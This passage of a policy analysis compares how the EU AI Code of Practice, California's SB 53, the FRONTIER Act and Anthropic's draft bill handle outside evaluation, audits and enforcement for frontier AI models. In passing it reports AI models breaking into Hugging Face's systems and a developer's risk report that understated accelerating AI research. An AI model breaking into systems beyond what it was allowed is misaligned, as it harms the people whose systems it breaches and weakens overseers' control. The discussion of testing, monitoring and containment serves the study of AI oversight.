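None of the three papers objects to the words "state of the art". The companies' complaints of uncertainty were about the duties that the drafters had added. Microsoft argued that compulsory external assessment "creates legal uncertainty" because the science of evaluation was young, there were few expert assessors, and there was no established way to tell whether their tests were valid. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) complained more broadly that the final Code's testing duties were very extensive but vaguely worded. It was especially worried about the duty to keep searching for conceivable new risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society for which hardly any established methods exist.

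The companies also argued that the Code went beyond the Act. Google complained that the second draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. Microsoft pointed to a recital in the Act that lets developers use internal or external testing as appropriate, so it argued that the Code should encourage external assessment rather than require it. This reading is fair, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it.

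According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters said they drew on feedback, research on AI governance, international approaches and industry best practice for the third draft. The Act provides for codes of practice to take international approaches into account, which partly answers the charge that the drafters went beyond it. They could also answer that signing is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign may face closer scrutiny, as Prović points out, which makes the choice less free. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) compared the Code with harmonised standards, which companies may in theory ignore but usually follow because the alternatives cost more.

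The final Code requires external assessment, but its exceptions partly reflect Microsoft's position. Microsoft had proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The Code's two exceptions correspond to the first and third conditions. The drafters did not adopt the second, so internal expertise does not exempt a company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless told Reuters that the company would probably sign, as reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

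### Meta refuses to sign

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

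Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. The company must still persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, with only the Act's phrase "state of the art" to guide it. A company that mainly wanted certainty would have had a good reason to sign. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, also notes that following the Code may reduce a fine.

Kaplan's other reason explains the decision better. If Meta believed that the Act required less than the Code, it could stay out of the Code and defend a narrower reading of the Act later. That position is coherent, but it means accepting more uncertainty in exchange for fewer obligations.

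### Too vague and too prescriptive

Industry groups called the EU's rules both too vague and too detailed, sometimes in the same statement. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by BDI, the main German industry federation, criticised a draft for its "highly demanding and costly" burdens and for failing to provide "adequate guidance". One possible explanation is that these groups would have objected to any rule.

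But a company can want certainty about the result it must achieve and freedom over how to achieve it without contradicting itself. Suppose the AI Office announced that a hacking test must have at least an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model, but left the method to developers. With the thirty-machine network, a developer could comply by giving the model twenty attempts, which detected the danger 87% of the time, or save money with ten, which detected it 83% of the time. But it could not comply by halving the computing time for each of the twenty attempts.

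This is roughly what the companies said they wanted. Microsoft asked in February 2025 for "outcome-oriented and less prescriptive" measures. As an example of a measure that was too prescriptive, it cited the second draft's proposal that developers commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours to safety work, which could discourage a company from automating that work. Google wanted the drafters to tie the Code's performance indicators to safety without prescribing how to achieve it.

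But a rule about results requires somebody to measure them. The 87% in the example is based on an assumed rate at which a dangerous model would break in, and no developer knows that rate for a real model. Until someone does, a rule about results has to rely on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The final Code replaced the percentage of engineering hours with a requirement for "adequate" staffing and budgets, which gives companies more freedom but is much harder to check.

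In its statement on the final Code, Bitkom welcomed the Code's focus on results and its freedom of method, but complained about vaguely worded duties. Both reactions are reasonable, but for most of the dangers the Code covers, nobody can yet write a precise rule that focuses on results and leaves the method open.

The wish for clear results also does not explain the objection to external evaluation. A duty to hire an outside evaluator is one of the easier duties in the Code to check, and making it optional would have given companies more freedom without making the required result any clearer. Microsoft argued more persuasively that nobody had agreed on who was qualified to do the work. A list of approved evaluators would have solved that problem without making the duty voluntary.

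### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Safety advocates can object that signatories still make the most important choices. Signatories design their own tests, subject to the Code's conditions, and define the tiers of danger that determine whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this part of the Code closely. It commits the company to staying within "acceptable risk levels", and outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken that promise.

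The Code limits this discretion somewhat. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer has to justify them and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something. For example, if the threshold is ten successful break-ins and the model achieves eight, but the developer's past tests have usually underestimated its models by about three, a developer using a sensible margin would treat the score as eleven, which is over the threshold. But the Code doesn't require the threshold to be ten rather than fifteen.

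Critics feared that companies' influence on the drafting would make the Code too weak. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy warned that it might become a "meaningless document that merely legitimizes existing practices". Seven members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act objected that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had accused large technology companies of lobbying to dilute the Code.

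The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They have a good answer to Küsters on evaluations, because the text sets a standard that goes beyond best practice and so can't simply endorse what companies already do. The Code also states that the most effective methods are still hard to find, which is a reason not to require the same tests of everyone.

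Their best defence is that officials can reject a developer's choices. The AI Office receives the developer's full framework, including thresholds that a company such as xAI doesn't publish, and the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If a developer set its limit at eighteen break-ins out of twenty, the office could challenge it. But the office needs staff who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The chairs themselves asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to review the Code regularly, for example every two years.

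The chairs also agreed with industry on one point, that the Commission should narrow the scope so that the strictest duties would apply only to the most capable models. They had written the chapter for five to fifteen frontier developers, but the Act's computing threshold already covered about 33 models by Prović's count.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, have a model taken off the market and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Just before enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

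The breach of Hugging Face had just shown how much the EU relied on developers for information. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. On its face, this covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting duty. The deadline is also far easier to apply than "state of the art", because an official can check it by comparing two dates.

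Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early December, there was no public sign that it had fined a developer for inadequate evaluations, so no decision yet shows how far below the forefront a test can fall before the office objects.

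The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not settle the question either. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code's evaluation measures since July 2025.

The AI Office has begun to explain other parts of the Code. On October 28, 2026, it published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for the part that most needs clarification. The report came out more than fifteen months after the Code and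 almost three months after enforcement began, so developers had to make their first decisions without it. The commitment already named the roles a company should fill and who should fill them, in far more detail than the Code gives for a hacking test. A similar checklist for evaluations could specify what budget a developer should give its model and how many attempts to run, and the AI Office could revise it as the methods improved.

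## Outside standards, audits and evaluators as an answer to both criticisms

If a law requires "appropriate" safeguards or "reasonable care", somebody has to decide whether twenty test attempts on a thirty-machine network are enough. Safety advocates expect leniency if the developer decides, and industry groups expect uncertainty if a court decides after a disaster. An outsider who decided before release could in principle satisfy both groups. How well each proposal would do this depends on who interprets the duty, when, and what they compare the developer's work with.

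| Arrangement | Who interprets the duty | When | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | The developer | When it writes its plan | Its own judgement |
| Negligence law | A court | After harm | Reasonable care |
| Compliance audit | An auditor | Once a year | The developer's plan |
| Minimum contents | A legislature or agency | Before the developer writes its plan | Published requirements |
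| Licensed evaluators | A private firm with a government licence | At least every six months | What would make the risk acceptable |
| Industry standards body | An organisation set up by developers | Before release | The body's own tests |
| Safe harbour | Whoever certifies the developer | Before harm | The conditions of the certificate |

### Audits of a developer's own plan

Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require similar audits nationwide for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

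Neither audit judges the plan itself, so a developer can pass with a weak one. If a developer promises only a short quiz on network security and runs it, the auditor has to report that the developer complied. The report is accurate, but a customer who sees "independently audited" may think the auditor evaluated the model.

A careful developer may even get a worse audit report than a less careful one. Suppose one developer makes forty promises that an auditor can check, another makes five, and each has a 98% chance of keeping any given promise for the year. The first has a 45% chance of keeping them all, and the second has a 90% chance. Under Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether the developer "substantially complied", which reduces the problem, but a longer plan still gives the auditor more to criticise.

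Compliance audits help more with promises that outsiders can't check. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have found out how many of OpenAI's staff used the model and whether the safeguards against misalignment existed. The auditor would also have had to define "large-scale internal deployment" and defend that definition in a signed report. But the audit covers only the document the developer adopts to comply with the law, which in Anthropic's case would presumably be its thin Frontier Compliance Framework.

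### Minimum contents for every plan

A legislature or agency can also set minimum requirements for what a plan must contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue such requirements for safety frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to address a list of topics much like California's, including the thresholds "utilized by such developer".

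The effect would depend largely on how far the Under Secretary's regulations went. They could require every developer to state the computing budget for each attempt, name the score that triggers a safeguard, and define words such as "large-scale". Developers would then find it difficult to write a plan so vague that nobody could show they had broken it. But a developer could still set its threshold at eighteen break-ins out of twenty unless the regulations also limited the threshold. An official who set that limit would take over part of the developer's judgement about tolerable risk, and the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to do so at this stage.

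### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's more ambitious remedy applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which discussed a June draft, compared the evaluator's work to a crash test and contrasted it with an audit of whether a company had kept its word.

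To get a licence, an evaluator would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element was adequate and that the evaluator was independent of the AI industry. The evaluator would then judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including those for models used only by the developer's own staff. It would report to the government and the developer at least every six months.

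Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, favours this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Evaluators can change their tests as models change, and they lose their licence if their methods become obsolete.

Under the bill, a developer would also learn within weeks what one qualified outsider thought, much earlier than in a negligence case. It would have fourteen days to say how it would respond to the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If the evaluator was satisfied, the developer would have a favourable report from before any disaster, though a jury could still disagree with it.

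The bill's weakness is its standard, which treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance to 1% and prevent $4 billion in expected losses. Under Judge Hand's formula for reasonable care, the developer would clearly have to take that precaution, but the bill's definition already counts the risk as acceptable without it. The Under Secretary could demand more through the minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition gives the developer of a very useful model a good argument for doing less.

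The consequences of an unfavorable report are also limited. The bill itself does not prohibit releasing a model whose safeguards an evaluator finds inadequate, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then order the model suspended.

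Fines would be heavier than under the state laws. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day, so a 250-day violation could cost $250 million. In the example of two competing developers, that equals the whole advantage of light testing. The fines apply to a developer that breaks its framework or obstructs its evaluator, but not to one whose plan the evaluator merely considers too weak.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. The bill does not appear to have left the committee by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that committees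 approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The bill would override state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called an earlier version the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

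### Anthropic's draft and the market for easy audits

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the 37-page draft had no sponsor, its findings section was empty and its penalties were still in brackets. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relied on outside evaluators.

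| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Firms that the Commerce Department licenses | Firms that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| How often | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
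| Length of the first suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |

Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock objected that auditors would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

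Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a bad result would cost it $100 million in safeguards and delay. A strict evaluator charges $5 million and detects a dangerous model 87% of the time. A lenient one charges $1 million and detects it 24% of the time, like the test on half the computing budget. Leaving accidents aside, the strict evaluator costs the developer $39.8 million on average and the lenient one $10.6 million. The strict evaluator would lose the contract even if it worked for free. The race to the bottom would then continue among evaluators, each lowering its standards to keep customers.

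According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft let developers pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't prevent the developer from hiring a different evaluator next time.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat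 some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this arrangement. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings, and could revoke the licence of an evaluator that passed unsafe models. But developers would still choose their evaluators. Few companies meet the spending threshold, so an evaluator might have only five customers and risk losing a fifth of its income by displeasing one. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the June draft had relied on state-licensed evaluators. Moving licensing to the Commerce Department would stop evaluators from looking for the state with the easiest licence.

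Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. He said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states would keep a role in "standards for independent evaluators" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This would partly meet Bullock's objection, since a state could then set standards where the federal law had none. But developers would not get a single national standard, which is the usual reason for overriding state laws. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called for a "qualified" evaluator, but the draft gave nobody the job of checking the qualifications.

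Critics also attacked the procedure for stopping a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before the developer gets a hearing, though in most cases the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem.

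Cimino argued that a power to halt models needs a meaningful standard because it could be abused, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thought that a model that might cause irreversible harm should be taken down before anyone argues the case. Which approach is better depends partly on how long a court would take, because a wrongful suspension of a few days harms a developer far less than one of several months.

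Hashim said the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, containment failures and automated AI research. These are improvements, but an evaluator that competes on leniency would have little reason to enforce them.

### An industry body and privately written rules

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

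A shared test would stop a developer from choosing a lighter test than its rivals use. It would also give developers more certainty than a phrase like "state of the art" does. But if a standards body's members write the test, they have a reason to choose one that all their models can pass. FINRA has less freedom to do this because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. Most brokers who deal with the public also have to join FINRA. An AI standards body without similar oversight could set a standard low enough for every member to meet, and if membership were voluntary, a developer that found the standard too high could leave.

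Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models instead. A competitor would have an incentive to be strict, whereas the usual problem is leniency. But it might exaggerate a danger to delay a rival's release, and it would learn a good deal about the rival's product. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people in the industry doubted such fierce competitors would agree to this.

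Accounting offers a more developed model of private rules under public oversight. A private board writes the American accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to follow them. This answers the complaint about uncertainty fairly well, since a company can look up how to record a lease. The standards didn't prevent Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from providing it with other services. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. A system for AI testing modelled on accounting would need inspections as well as standards, and it would have to begin without decades of agreed practice.

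Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a broader version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide the result it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the result. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic's draft also let companies choose their evaluator, but it left out the licence, which is meant to stop evaluators from competing on leniency.

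The proposal works best where the government can observe the result. Suppose a lax evaluator leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one leaves 0.1%. After ten years, the lax evaluator has a 90% chance of a spotless record and the strict one has a 99% chance. A regulator that waited for a catastrophe usually couldn't tell them apart. It could instead give every evaluator a model it knew could break into the thirty-machine network, and see which evaluators found that it could.

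A government body could also do the testing itself. OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers couldn't shop around with only one evaluator. Staffing it would be difficult, as the EU's small evaluation unit suggests.

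### A safe harbour for developers that pass

Under all of these arrangements, a jury could still disagree with the evaluator later. A safe harbour removes that danger for some claims by protecting a developer that has passed an approved assessment. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

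This is the most complete answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it makes any weakness in the assessment more harmful. Suppose certification depends on a test that detects 87% of dangerous models. The other 13% reach the market with a certificate, and people harmed by one of them might be unable to recover damages from its developer. If certifiers compete for customers and settle on the half-budget test, 76% of dangerous models get certified. Developers would also have less reason to look for dangers that the official test misses.

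A law could instead treat a pass as evidence of reasonable care that a victim may rebut, for example by showing that the developer concealed a test result. Developers would have less certainty about their liability but more reason to keep looking for problems after passing.

The FRONTIER Act protects evaluators rather than developers from liability. A victim could sue a licensed evaluator only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few evaluators could get insurance against a $100 billion catastrophe. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so an evaluator that ran a sloppy test would risk only its licence and its reputation.

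### What outside reviewers have found

Outside review has already corrected a developer's account of its own risks. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. With such acceleration, models could gain dangerous abilities before the company has tested for them.

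A compliance audit could easily have missed this, because Anthropic had promised to report on its risks and had done so. The disagreement was over whether the report got the pace right. METR could judge that because it compared the report with evidence about the company rather than with the company's plan.

However, readers can't repeat METR's analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something could give the same one. The FRONTIER Act would address this by giving the public a redacted report that explains what is missing, and letting the Commerce Department and the Attorney General demand the full version. Officials could also challenge a redaction as too broad.

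Outside evaluators are also limited by their access, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. A licensed evaluator would have a legal right to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and its report would have to describe any material limits on its access.

Independence is harder to legislate because the field is so small. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, and it says it takes no money from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Industry officials argue, correctly, that former employees are well suited to evaluating models, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has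 a reason to be lenient even if the company pays them nothing.

The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to show their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" but doesn't specify how long former industry employees must wait before becoming evaluators. A rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to the industry could leave too few people who understand the models. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems and are further from the industry. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

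Even a good evaluator can only report a danger. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen said these tools include standards for measurement, ways to report failed checks, and mandatory repairs. The first two are prominent in the FRONTIER Act, but mandatory repairs depend mostly on regulations that nobody has written yet.

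### The case for leaving the choice to developers

The main argument for keeping developers in charge is that they know the most about their models. A White House official told Axios that the companies had the most expertise and were "not 12-year-olds". The official said that if they considered the situation so dire, they had every right and ability to restrain their own models. But as the two-developer example shows, each developer may want restraint and still lose by going first.

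The administration has backed this view with a voluntary agreement. In late September 2026, President Trump hosted a signing ceremony for a safety pact that he called "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as a path towards self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies may quickly accept voluntary terms that Congress would take years to pass. But a voluntary pact leaves the signatories to interpret their own promises, and Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI criticised other voluntary measures for depending on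 the companies' goodwill.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes something more restrained than a general exemption. It combines disclosure by developers with a stronger role for the common law, including negligence, and provides for a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Developers would choose their methods while the public learned from the disclosures and the courts dealt with any harm. The proposal relies on the courts where they are weakest, because a catastrophe within those three years could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

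In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and the other contributors support SB 53's reliance on companies' expertise, but write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and that the law should not be "the final chapter". Several of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. The moves don't discredit the report, but they show again how few experts work outside both the companies and the government.

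Discretion also allows developers to use a variety of tests. If every developer runs the same official test and it fails to detect a new kind of attack, they will all miss it. Five different tests that each fail to detect it 30% of the time will all fail only about 0.2% of the time, if their failures are independent. This benefit disappears if developers don't share what they find, or if competition pushes them all towards light tests. Licensing several evaluators could preserve much of the variety.

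Developers' expertise also justifies less discretion than they usually claim. A developer may well be the best judge of how to build a realistic simulated network, but that gives it no special authority to decide how many break-ins the public should tolerate. A law could let the developer design the test, have an evaluator check that the test would detect a real danger, and have a public body set the acceptable level of risk.

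### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

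Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, warned that the new duties could become a "moat" that protected OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had already begun to pay for such measures, so a legal requirement would add less to its costs than to those of a company starting from nothing. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

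The suspicion is reasonable, but SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold limits the effect. The smallest companies would be affected only if the new rules covered more companies than the current framework duty does. The burden would be heaviest for companies just above the threshold. If the necessary staff and software cost $100 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 17% for one with $600 million. The computing cost of monitoring is less of a barrier, because it grows with the amount of training a company does.

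Kimura accepted that the rules could favour OpenAI and still be necessary. The rules would also be easier to apply than most of SB 53. An inspector can tell from a developer's records whether it monitored a training run, without first deciding what "appropriate" means. Someone would still have to decide how good the monitoring has to be.
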